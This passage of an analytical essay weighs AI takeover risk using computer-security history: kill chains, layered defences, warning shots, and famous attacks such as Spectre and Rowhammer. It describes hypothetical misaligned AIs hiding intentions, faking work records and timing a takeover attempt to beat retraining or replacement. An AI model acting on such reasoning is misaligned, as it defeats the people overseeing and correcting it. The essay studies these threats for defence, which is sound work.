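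The pessimist's best reply is that the later chances should not stay at 10%. If governments ignored a smaller disaster, they may be badly placed to fight an AI, and if researchers could not align the AI, it is probably hard to understand as well. Suppose the first hope has a 20% chance of preventing takeover. If the other four also have 20% each, the chance of takeover is 33%. If each failure makes the next hope less likely to succeed, so that the five chances are 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%, the chance of takeover is 66%.

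## Does an attacker need only one success, or does the defender get many chances?

People who work in computer security often say that attackers have to be right only once, while defenders have to be right every time. The same idea makes a long list of takeover routes look alarming, since an AI needs only one that works and people have to block them all. The security writer Bruce Schneier says attack is easier than defence on the internet because modern networks are very complex, and because attackers choose when and how to strike while defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack.

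The Irish Republican Army (IRA) used an early version of the saying in 1984, after its bomb in a Brighton hotel killed five people but missed its main target, the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher. It told her that "we only have to be lucky once", while she would have to be lucky always. According to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, the bomber had hidden the device 24 days earlier, and nobody found it. But the saying leaves out what can happen to attackers who fail. The police caught the bomber and he went to prison, and the IRA never killed Thatcher.

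Some security specialists reject the claim that an attacker needs only one success. Sanabria (2023), in *Myths and Lies in InfoSec*, calls it wrong and bad for defenders' morale. *Five Lies and a Truth*, a talk on the same subject, attributes the mistake to a narrow view of an attack that includes only the moment when the attacker gets in.

### Seven chances to stop an attack

A *kill chain* is the sequence of stages an attacker must complete, each of which gives the defender a chance to stop the attack. The armed forces first used the term for the steps in finding and hitting a target. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written at the defence company Lockheed Martin, applied it to hackers who spend years trying to steal secrets from the same organisations. The paper divided a break-in into seven stages.

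| Stage | What the attacker does | One way to spot or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches targets, for example by collecting email addresses | Watch for odd visits to the company's website |
| Weaponisation | Hides malicious code in an ordinary-looking file | Scan network traffic for known malicious code |
| Delivery | Sends the file, often by email | Filter emails, and train staff to be suspicious |
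| Exploitation | Uses a software flaw to run the code | Fix the flaw |
| Installation | Leaves a "backdoor", a program that lets the attacker return | Run antivirus software |
| Command and control | Gives the backdoor instructions from a distant server | Block the connection |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data | Log what users do, and set up decoys |

Their example is a series of three attacks on Lockheed Martin in March 2009. On 3 March, five people received an email about an aerospace conference. The attached PDF used a flaw that Adobe had announced but not yet fixed. Another email came the next day from the same address, with the same malicious code inside a different document. The third, on 23 March, looked unrelated. It came from a new address under the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup", and its PowerPoint attachment used a flaw that neither Microsoft nor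 the defenders knew existed.

The defenders stopped all three attacks. In the third, the hackers changed the stage that defenders usually worry about most, but they sent the email through the same internet address as in the second attack and reused the same backdoor. Hutchins and his co-authors conclude that every repeated attempt puts the attacker at risk, because anything it shares with an earlier attempt can give it away. To be safe, the attacker would have to change every stage at once, which takes a lot of work. They argue that attackers who keep trying have no built-in advantage over defenders.

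One case study can't establish that. The defenders wrote it about attacks they had caught, so it leaves out any they missed. The argument also relies on attackers reusing their tools to save money. An AI that writes software cheaply could make a new backdoor for each attempt, although the backdoors might still share unintended patterns.

In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, the security analyst Richard Bejtlich (2009) describes the defender's dilemma, in which an intruder has to break into only one machine to compromise an organisation. He calls the reverse the *intruder's dilemma*, in which the defender has to detect only one sign of the intruder to start responding. Bigger intrusions are harder to hide because they leave more signs. Bejtlich adds that all this depends on how much of the network the defenders can see, which they often don't control.

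An attacker may need only one success to get in, but the defender can then have many chances to catch it. An AI that tried to seize power would still have a lot to do once it got in, starting with securing a base, and no one could raise the alarm before it finished.

Other routes give defenders fewer chances. In a handover, there is no intruder to detect. A pandemic attack takes long preparation, but defenders can only catch the attacker in the act before the pathogen is released, because it then spreads without the attacker's help.

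### The same defences, from 8% to 66%

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven stages has an independent 30% chance of stopping an attack. Each stage alone would miss 70% of attacks, but an attack has to get past all seven, and the chance of that is 0.7⁷, or about 8.2%.

If each attempt has an 8.2% chance of success, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 1 − (1 − 0.082)¹⁰ = 57.5% chance of succeeding at least once. The saying that an attacker needs only one success describes this situation. But if the first failure exposes the attacker and ends the campaign, the chance stays at 8.2%, however many attempts the attacker had planned.

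Most campaigns probably fall between these extremes. Suppose defenders notice half of the failed attempts and permanently shut the attacker out after half of those they notice. Each failure then has a 25% chance of ending the campaign, and the attacker has a 26% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

Failures can also change the odds of the next attempt. If the defenders learn enough from the first failure to raise each check's chance of stopping an attempt from 30% to 40%, every later attempt has a 2.8% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 29%. If the attacker learns more than the defenders do and each check's chance drops to 20%, every later attempt has a 21% chance of success, and the chance over ten attempts is 89%.

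So far, we have assumed that the seven checks are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that one blind spot defeats them all, perhaps because the attacker controls a log-in system they all trust. A single attempt then has a 20% + (80% × 8.2%) = 27% chance of success. Part of the increase from 8.2% comes from weaker checks, since each now stops 24% of attacks on average. Seven independent checks of that strength would let 15% of attacks through, and the rest of the increase comes from the checks failing together. Adding more checks with the same blind spot could not bring the chance of success below 20%.

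| Situation | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 8.2% |
| Up to ten attempts, and the first failure ends the campaign | 8.2% |
| Up to ten attempts, and each failure has a 25% chance of ending the campaign | 26% |
| One attempt, with a 20% chance of a blind spot | 27% |
| Ten independent attempts | 58% |
| Ten attempts, with a 20% chance of a lasting blind spot | 66% |

People who quote the saying and people who reject it can agree on how strong each check is and still be at opposite ends of this table. They disagree about whether defenders notice failed attempts and act on them, and whether the checks fail together.

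### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) provides recent evidence on how long intruders go unnoticed. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, based its figures on more than 500,000 hours of investigating break-ins during 2025. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone found out, up from 11 days the year before.

Intruders who wanted to stay hidden went undetected for much longer, with a median of 122 days both for spies and for North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT workers. Attackers using one backdoor, called BRICKSTORM, stayed for an average of 393 days. They put it on devices such as routers, which usually can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders, according to *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's own summary of the findings (Kutscher, 2026). Many organisations also keep their activity logs for only 90 days,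 so by the time they find such an intruder, they have deleted the record of how it got in.

The organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of the cases, up from 43% a year earlier. Outsiders alerted it in 34% of cases, and the attackers themselves did so in the other 14%, often to demand a ransom, which an AI preparing a takeover would have no reason to do.

These figures leave out two groups that would shift them in opposite directions if included. Mandiant can only investigate break-ins that somebody eventually discovers, so the best-hidden intruders are missing. Attacks that failed early are mostly missing too, because a company that blocks a malicious email doesn't need to hire investigators. Mandiant's cases are therefore poor evidence of how many attacks succeed, but they show that an intruder who gets in and avoids attention can often remain for months.

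The North Korean workers may be the closest comparison to a misaligned AI. The company had hired them and given them access, so they did not have to break in. An AI that a company runs on its own servers would start from a similar position, and Karnofsky imagines such AIs faking their records to appear to be doing their jobs. But a company can record everything an AI reads and writes, which it could not do with a person working from home.

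### Noticing is not enough

Security staff often see the first sign of an attack and dismiss it as trivial. Criminals now commonly divide the work, so that one group gets in with something unremarkable, such as a fake browser update, and a second group does the damage. In 2022 the first group typically took more than eight hours to hand over access. Mandiant found that the median in 2025 was 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group may not act immediately, but it is ready to. Staff who notice the alert but leave it until the afternoon may be too late to stop the attack.

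The psychologist James Reason describes near misses as "free lessons", but only for organisations whose staff report them (*Human error*, 2000). He thinks the absence of any such habit in the Soviet Union contributed crucially to the Chernobyl disaster. People don't report mistakes if they expect punishment, so he recommends agreeing in advance on which errors deserve blame.

Reason contrasts this with aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants that do dangerous work but have few accidents. Their staff expect failures and rehearse for them, including kinds that have never happened. When something goes wrong, they look for weaknesses across the whole system instead of making one local repair. These organisations show that acting on warnings is possible, but they also have a clear purpose, long experience with the same equipment and strong reasons to avoid accidents.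 A company racing to release a new AI system has a much less clear purpose and much less experience with its equipment, and its competitors give it a reason not to slow down.

### When the holes line up

Reason also proposed the *Swiss cheese model*, the best-known picture of how several defences fail at once. Each layer of protection is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that keep opening, closing and moving. One hole rarely matters, because there is another slice behind it. An accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up.

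Some holes come from what people do just before or during an accident, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. Others come from decisions that designers and managers made years earlier, such as installing an alarm that nobody trusts. Reason argues that the first kind are hard to predict in detail, but people can find and fix the second kind before an accident. He compares individual errors to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many you swat unless you drain the swamps where they breed, and so he recommends fixing the conditions that lead to errors.

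The layers in this picture are not necessarily independent. *Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry in a patient-safety glossary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives an example of layers failing together. Hospitals have several checks against operating on the wrong part of the body. Staff label the X-ray, the surgeon and patient mark the place together, and someone checks the mark in the operating room. An emergency can make all of these checks fail. The patient is unconscious, a hurried technician mislabels the film, and the surgeon first sees the patient on the operating table. The entry describes such failures as "distressingly" common in health care.

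Leonard Dung and Florian Mai apply this to AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one technique.

They then compared seven real techniques for aligning AI and asked which of seven conditions would defeat each one. They judged that one condition, an AI learning to behave well in training but behaving differently in situations it has not met before, could defeat six of the seven techniques. Three of the cheapest techniques, which all train an AI on feedback from people or weaker AIs, shared almost all their weaknesses. Other techniques complemented each other. For example, an AI that is only pretending to be aligned could fool a method that reads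 and edits its internal workings, but having AIs debate in front of a human judge might expose it. Two debating AIs might conspire, but that would not affect the method that reads and edits internal workings.

Dung and Mai describe this analysis as exploratory and based on their judgement instead of experiments, but their practical advice does not depend on its details. They recommend giving priority to techniques that fail for different reasons, even if those techniques are weaker. Suppose an existing check fails 10% of the time. Adding a second check that fails 5% of the time, but always in cases the first also misses, would leave a 5% risk. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, would leave a 3% risk.

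An attacker makes the problem worse than it is in a hospital, because Reason's holes line up by accident, whereas a hacker looks for places where they already do. Mandiant describes ransomware gangs that attack the system that controls who may log in. Once they control it, they can create administrator accounts that skip the usual password checks, and in some cases they have locked defenders out of their own emergency accounts. They also delete the backups that many companies were relying on as a last resort. Mandiant advises keeping backups and recovery systems separate from the main network, so that one break-in can't reach both.

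### Would a failed attempt warn us?

A *warning shot* is an event that shows people the danger while they still have time to respond, such as a failed takeover attempt. If one is likely, people are closer to the second row of the table than the fifth, because the first attempt would probably fail and they could then prevent a second.

The usual reply is that a capable AI would wait. It would understand that a failed attempt would expose it, so it would behave well until it was confident of winning. Its first attempt would then succeed. This requires the AI to become good at judging its chances and hiding its intentions before it becomes strong enough to try.

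*Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that waiting is also risky for the AI. Further training might change its goals, which it would see as a disaster, or the developers might replace it with a newer model. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 60% chance that its developers will replace it first. Waiting gives it a 40% × 60% = 24% chance, so if it has nothing to lose, it should attack now. If the chance of replacement were 20%, waiting would give it a 48% chance, and it should wait. An AI that attacks at 30% will fail 70% of the time, so an impatient AI is more likely to produce a warning.

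Readers of the post disagreed about how an AI would decide whether to attempt a takeover. One thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success would reason quite well, so reckless attempts would come only from weaker systems. Another replied that an AI could be good at understanding the world and still be bad at reasoning about its own future versions, because its training had never required that. A third doubted that AIs would have fixed goals to protect, and without them they would have no reason to hurry. A fourth pointed out that an AI that could not win might prefer to negotiate. None of this rules out a failed attempt, and one is more plausible because companies replace their models so often. But the attempts most likely to fail would come from the weakest AIs, and people may not take those attempts seriously.

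*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects that a failed attempt would look clumsy, and that people might react as they would to a small child making death threats. They could say it was a close call, or that nothing bad had happened.

Serious harm might not be enough either. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, sets out eight conditions for a warning to work. The event has to happen, and early enough for people to respond. It has to be vivid, sudden and surprising. People have to blame AI and turn against further AI development instead of asking for more AI to protect them. Someone also has to have a suitable policy ready.

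A pandemic made with AI's help would be a vivid warning, but scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and proving that an AI had helped design a virus would be harder still. Governments would also want AI to help them find treatments. Cyberattacks are easier to trace. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign in which its Claude model had done most of the work without human help. The company responded that the same abilities make Claude crucial for cyber defence. The post concludes that there may well never be a warning that leads to an adequate response, so governments should act now.

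This list is useful, but there are two reasons not to read too much into the conclusion. First, a list of eight conditions makes success look unlikely in the same way as a long chain of premises, but several of the eight go together. An attack that killed a million people would probably be vivid, sudden and surprising. Second, the post examines pandemics, military uses and criminal hacking, but leaves AI that goes rogue by itself for future research. If a rogue AI were caught attempting a takeover, it would be much easier to blame AI and harder to respond by calling for more of it.

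AI companies may respond less to a warning shot than governments would. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies racing to build AGI, where the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster harms both, whoever causes it. A warning shot makes both companies expect a worse disaster, but each would suffer the same extra harm from a disaster whether it led or dropped out, so the warning doesn't change its decision. If each company thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the warning can even speed up the race. In the model, a warning helps only if it leads governments to change the incentives, for example by making companies pay for the harm they cause. This result depends on the winner taking nearly everything, and the model doesn't let the companies make an agreement. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that frightened companies would slow down by themselves.

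How people respond to a warning matters as much as whether they respond. The obvious response to a failed attack with a pathogen is better protection against pathogens, and *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* treats this as one way to waste a warning. The attempt would have shown that the AI was hostile, which matters much more than the method it chose. If people blocked only the failed route and left the AI running, it would probably still have another that worked, as in the earlier example of five routes.

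## What does computer security's record of unforeseen attacks show?

Blocking only the method that failed makes sense if defenders know the other methods. Computer security is a good place to check whether they usually do, because its specialists have spent decades listing ways to attack a computer, guarding against each one, and later learning what they got wrong.

### Four assumptions that failed

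In the mid-1990s, cryptographers judged a code mainly by how hard its mathematics was to solve. Paul Kocher found that an attacker could work out the secret key without solving that mathematics, by timing the computer as it decoded messages. To decode a message, many systems multiply numbers over and over, following a key made of 1s and 0s. In the simplest version, the computer does an extra multiplication for each 1 but not for each 0, so the time it takes depends on the key.

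Experts already knew that timing could leak information. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that it could reveal the whole key, though he wrote that intuition might suggest only a small leak, such as the number of 1s in the key. Each 1 requires an extra multiplication, which takes slightly longer for some messages than for others. An attacker who knows the messages can predict how the timings should vary if a particular digit is a 1, then compare that with the real timings to recover the key digit by digit. With 250 timings, the method told a right guess from a wrong one about 88% of the time.

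The obvious remedy is to make every calculation take the same time, but this is hard because many parts of a computer add small variations. Adding random delays only forces the attacker to collect more timings. Kocher recommended *blinding*, in which the computer multiplies each message by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards, so the attacker no longer knows the calculation's input. He released an unfinished draft in December 1995, with a notice headed *Announce* (1995), because products already in use were at risk.

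To take control of a program, attackers have to divert it from its normal course and then make it do something they want. For years they did the second by inserting their own instructions. Defenders responded with a rule that no part of a program's memory may be both writable and runnable, so that anything an attacker writes into memory cannot run. By 2007, Windows and OpenBSD enforced the rule, and AMD and Intel had built support for it into their processors.

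Defenders knew that attackers could still misuse code already in the program, but considered this a weaker attack. They thought that they could delete the most dangerous functions, and that an attacker could only run whole functions one after another, without the branching that real programs need. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that this belief was "entirely untrue". An attacker could carry out any computation by chaining together enough fragments of two or three instructions each. Shacham called this *return-oriented programming*.

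Many of these fragments exist by accident. Instructions for Intel processors vary in length and run together, and Shacham compares them to English printed without spaces, in which a reader can find "dress" inside "address". One standard library, of a kind nearly every Unix program loads, contained thousands of useful fragments, and deleting functions does not get rid of them. Defenders later built protections against code reuse, but ten years after Shacham's paper, *The Dynamics of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* reported that attackers could easily find usable fragments despite the best of these protections.

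*Rowhammer* is an attack on memory chips, which store each 1 or 0 as a tiny electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and software relies on reads of one row leaving the others unchanged. Manufacturers had known since the first commercial chip of this type that neighbouring cells could disturb one another, so they insulated the cells and tested finished chips for errors. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that these precautions were no longer enough. Manufacturers had packed the cells so closely that reading one row many times made cells in nearby rows lose their charge too soon and change value. Repeated reads caused errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested, including all those made in 2012 and 2013.

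Kim and colleagues suspected that an attacker could use such errors to take over a machine, but left that for later research. Within a year two Google researchers, Seaborn and Dullien (2015), had built working attacks, and did not know how many vulnerable machines could be fixed. Mutlu and Kim, in *RowHammer*, describe the fault as perhaps the first circuit fault to become a practical and widespread security problem. Kim and colleagues proposed giving each use of a row a small chance of recharging its neighbours. A few uses do no harm, and thousands almost guarantee a recharge in time.

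The last case, *Spectre*, exploits the way processors save time by guessing. When a program's next step depends on data still on its way from memory, the processor predicts the outcome and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work. According to *SafeSpec* (2018), this technique dates from the 1950s, and designers did not think it harmful because the discarded work never showed in a program's results.

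Work that a processor discards still leaves a trace, because the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast store, and a later request for the same data comes back sooner. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* that an attacker could trick a program into fetching secrets during work the processor would later discard, then recover them by timing later requests. In one demonstration, code of the kind that web pages contain read the memory of the browser running it. The flaw affected processors from Intel, AMD and ARM in billions of devices.

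Kocher and colleagues called the available software fixes for Spectre stop-gaps and said a lasting solution would require changes to processors. Protecting the cache alone would probably not be enough, because almost any measurable side effect of the work the processor discards could leak secrets. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) notes that Spectre can target many of the types of speculation in modern processors. The patch that many computers already had against Meltdown, a closely related attack, did nothing to stop Spectre.

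### Known effects that experts had dismissed

In all four cases, experts knew about the underlying effect and thought it was minor. Cryptographers knew timing leaked something, and security engineers knew attackers could reuse code. Memory manufacturers tested for disturbance, and Intel had filed patents on the Rowhammer problem in 2012, two years before the paper. Processor designers knew wrong guesses changed the cache but believed this affected only speed.

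The attacks were therefore more like routes that somebody had considered and ruled out than routes nobody had listed. The defenders who dismissed code reuse gave two specific reasons why a known attack was limited, and neither held once Shacham used smaller pieces of code. A rebuttal of a takeover route has the same weakness if it covers only the version that people have examined. RAND's argument that too few warheads exist to kill everyone is stronger, because it applies to any plan that uses those warheads.

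Spectre also shows how defences that seem separate can fail together. Kocher and colleagues list several ways of keeping programs apart, including sandboxes (closed environments for untrusted code) and mathematical proofs that a program is safe. All of them depend on the processor carrying out instructions faithfully, so an engineer who had installed three of them would have had the same weakness in each.

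These cases are famous because the attacks worked, so they cannot show how often a dismissed effect turns out to be dangerous. Researchers who investigate a small leak and confirm that it is small rarely become famous. The cases also leave out attacks that spies discovered and kept secret.

None of the four attacks would have given an attacker control of much by itself. Spectre lets an attacker read secrets but not change them, and it is mainly dangerous when the attacker can already run code on the same processor. The attacker would still have had to complete the other stages of the kill chain.

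### Listing what is bad, or permitting only what is good

Marcus Ranum, who designed early firewalls (programs that filter network traffic), thought defenders were making a more basic mistake. His 2005 essay, *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, criticised "enumerating badness", the practice of listing every known attack and blocking each one. This had made sense when there were only about 15 well-known ways to break into a network. By 2005, a typical antivirus program recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer. He thought it absurd to track the 75,000 when he could permit the 30 and block everything else.

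He called this alternative "default deny". For an online banking project, he persuaded his client to admit only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses, instead of blocking known attacks. He applied the same idea to detection in a program he wrote in 1994, which discarded every log entry he knew was uninteresting and showed the administrator the rest. It revealed problems he would never have thought to look for.

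Ranum was equally scornful of "penetrate and patch", in which people find a hole, fix it and look for the next one. If that worked, he argued, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs after ten years of fixes. He preferred software designed in compartments from the start, such as the mail programs Postfix and Qmail, which had very few bugs.

Managers told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to list everything legitimate. He replied that a technology chief who doesn't know what the technology is doing cannot plan for anything else. Miessler, in *Markus Ranum an idealist to a fault*, has "major issues" with the essay but thinks it is a great idea to permit only what is known to be good. Still, it is harder to list the software of a large company, where somebody needs a new tool every week, than the thirty programs on one expert's computer.

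Default deny appeals to people worried about unlisted routes because it does not require them to predict the attack. If an AI may use only three specified tools, it cannot use a fourth, whether or not anyone has thought of the harm that tool could do. But return-oriented programming shows the limits of this approach. The rule that a program may run only its own code was a form of default deny, and Shacham's attack did harm without breaking it, by running pieces of the permitted code in an order the attacker chose.

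A rule that allows only approved actions could fail on both main routes to takeover. An AI trying to seize power might combine permitted actions in a way nobody intended. In a handover, people deliberately approve each new power, so the rule would never stop it.

### The backlog of 2026

Ranum's list of bad things is now far longer. Flaws found in widely used software usually get an entry in a public catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

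According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, and that share has stayed stable. Defenders can therefore concentrate on those few, and Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises them to set priorities by evidence of exploitation and by how exposed each system is. But with twice as many flaws, a stable share means that attackers exploit about twice as many, or roughly 1,400 for 2026, and defenders have to work out which ones they are.

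Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given companies and open-source developers access to the Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic reports some of the findings to the volunteers and companies who maintain open-source programs, and tracks them in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes an analysis of the figures for 2 November by Patrick Garrity, who works at VulnCheck.

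| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Total that Anthropic reports | 37,966 |
| In the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Valid and distinct | 5,276 |
| Valid, but not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers, but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Only about 4% of the valid findings in the ledger are marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic has added 4,613 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

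People still have to check what the AI finds. In October Anthropic said that its staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It has begun sending unverified reports to maintainers who ask for them, which shifts the checking to them without reducing it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as minor.

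AI can also write the fixes, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws in real software. The models often blocked only some of the ways to reach a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, but human patches fail in these ways too.

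The ledger probably makes the situation look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) argues in *Glasswing* that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Garrity has also found little sign that attackers are benefiting. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 catalogue entries, only two of which attackers are known to have exploited.

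Even so, the backlog matters for the dispute over routes, because skeptics often answer a described attack by saying that people could defend against it. Here defenders have a written list of thousands of specific, fixable weaknesses, and most remain unfixed.

### Closing a whole class of attack

Defenders do much better when they remove the conditions that a whole family of attacks needs. Programs in older languages such as C can write data outside the space set aside for it, and attackers have long used such errors to change what a program does. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these errors automatically, so the programmer does not need to know which attacks they would have allowed.

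Google has tried this on Android, its phone operating system. Google's security team reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other flaws increased.

Google reduced memory errors without rewriting its old code. It wrote more and more of its new code in memory-safe languages and kept repairing the rest. Most memory errors are in recent code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in older code, so the total fell even though a great deal of C remained. This is encouraging because it suggests that defenders can become safer without rebuilding everything.

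Memory-safe languages do not prevent other classes of flaw. In July 2026 researchers announced a flaw in WordPress, the program behind a large share of the world's websites, that let outsiders run their own code on a site without logging in. *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that attackers were using it shortly afterwards. The error allowed an outsider's text to act as a command to the site's database. It occurred even though WordPress is written in PHP, which already protects programmers from ordinary memory errors.

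A mathematical proof can cover every input to a program, including those no attacker has thought of, whereas testing can try only some. In *formal verification*, somebody states exactly what a program must never do, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the program never does it. Such proofs have taken a lot of labour. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years.

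A proof also guarantees only the stated property under the stated conditions. Suppose somebody proves that no program built from a certain library can crash with a memory error if the program does one thing at a time and its inputs stay below a set size. The proof would not cover larger inputs, and it would not show that the library gives the right answers or that its running time reveals no secret data.

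Proofs about software also usually assume that the hardware behaves as expected. Kocher and colleagues list proofs among the protections that Spectre undermines, and a proof that a program never writes to the wrong address does not stop Rowhammer from changing the data there.

These limits are much less severe than those of a list of known attacks, though. The skeptic's counterpart to a proof would be an argument that no AI could complete a particular step, whatever plan it used. Such an argument would cover unlisted routes that need the step. To reject it, a proponent would have to identify a false assumption, and could not just reply that the AI would think of something.

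### Why there have been so few disasters

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, drew a very different conclusion from the same record. In his 2019 paper, "Cybersecurity is not very important", he accepted that security is poor and breaches are increasing. But he argued that none of the predicted digital catastrophes had happened and that the world was "doing remarkably well overall", according to the abstract, which Schneier reproduced in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*. Odlyzko concluded that improvised repairs had been good enough and would probably continue to be.

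Odlyzko told *Communications of the ACM* that measures experts had recommended for decades would have prevented most of the damaging attacks. Organisations had not bothered with these measures because security was not very important to most of them. They dealt with ordinary crime and ordinary mistakes, and a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" seemed remote from their daily work. In his slides, *Cybersecurity and its limitations*, he recommends thinking of security as speed bumps that slow attackers down, instead of as absolute protection.

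This record is a good answer to the argument that an AI could take over by exploiting the flaws every computer has. Criminals and powerful states have had plenty of flaws to exploit for decades, and nobody has turned them into lasting control of a society, so breaking into computers is evidently much easier than using them to govern.

The figures for 2026 are only a partial test of this argument. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

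Most of the rise in exploitation came from flaws that already had a fix. Google's researchers think that attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program, find what the fix repaired, and attack anyone who has not installed it. This supports Odlyzko's point that familiar measures, such as prompt updating, would prevent a lot of harm, but it also means that people have less time to update. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 1.3% of the flaws found with AI's help, about the same as the overall rate, so these flaws are no less useful to attackers than others.

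Serious incidents still look more like the ones Odlyzko described than like a catastrophe. In September 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for about five weeks, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, put the cost at about £1.9 billion. The WordPress flaw exposed many websites at once, but site owners could install a fix.

The rarity of disasters depends on what attackers want as well as on what they can do. Criminals need victims who can pay and banks that can move the money, and governments that attack one another have to consider retaliation. Neither has much reason to cause a general collapse. A misaligned AI trying to take over might not have these reasons to hold back, so the record since the 1990s is weaker evidence about its behaviour. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has the same limitation, because it reflects only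 the flaws they have found worth using. They might use far more if writing an attack took almost no effort.

The improvised repairs Odlyzko describes also need people who understand the broken system and trustworthy computers to fix it with. A factory that loses its network can call in specialists and restore its records. Recovery would be much harder if thousands of organisations needed the same specialists in the same week, or if the AI they relied on for repairs were the attacker.

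The harm from poor security also depends on what computers control. Schneier (2019), in *Why Internet Security Is So Bad*, agreed that poor security had done people little harm so far, but worried that this would change as computers became able to act physically, making security "a matter of life and death". Most of the harm in Odlyzko's record was to data and money, which people can often restore or replace.

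## Do lessons from software and chess carry over to the physical world?

To take over, an AI would need access to computers, but also factories, electricity and the obedience of a great many people, none of which works quite like a program. People who expect a superhuman AI to get them anyway, though nobody can say how, usually compare the contest to a game of chess.

### The chess argument

People can be sure that a much stronger chess player will win without being able to predict the player's moves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell them apart by their moves, so he would guess the same next move for either, but he still predicts that Kasparov will win. He can also predict that a friend driving him through an unfamiliar city will get him to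 the airport, though he can't predict any of the turns.

*Vingean uncertainty* is the state of mind in which we become less sure of an agent's exact actions and more sure of the result. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence. The article *Vingean uncertainty* explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997.

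Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. You would make the same forecast for a player that picks one of the 20 at random, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random player. If the random player makes a strange move, it is probably a blunder, but a strange move by Deep Blue probably has a purpose you missed. You know that Deep Blue chooses its moves because they lead to a win, and the 5% forecasts don't include that.

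Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to AI in their book, using the chess program Stockfish. According to AI Frontiers, they call predicting how an AI would defeat humanity a "hard call" and predicting that it would win an "easy call".

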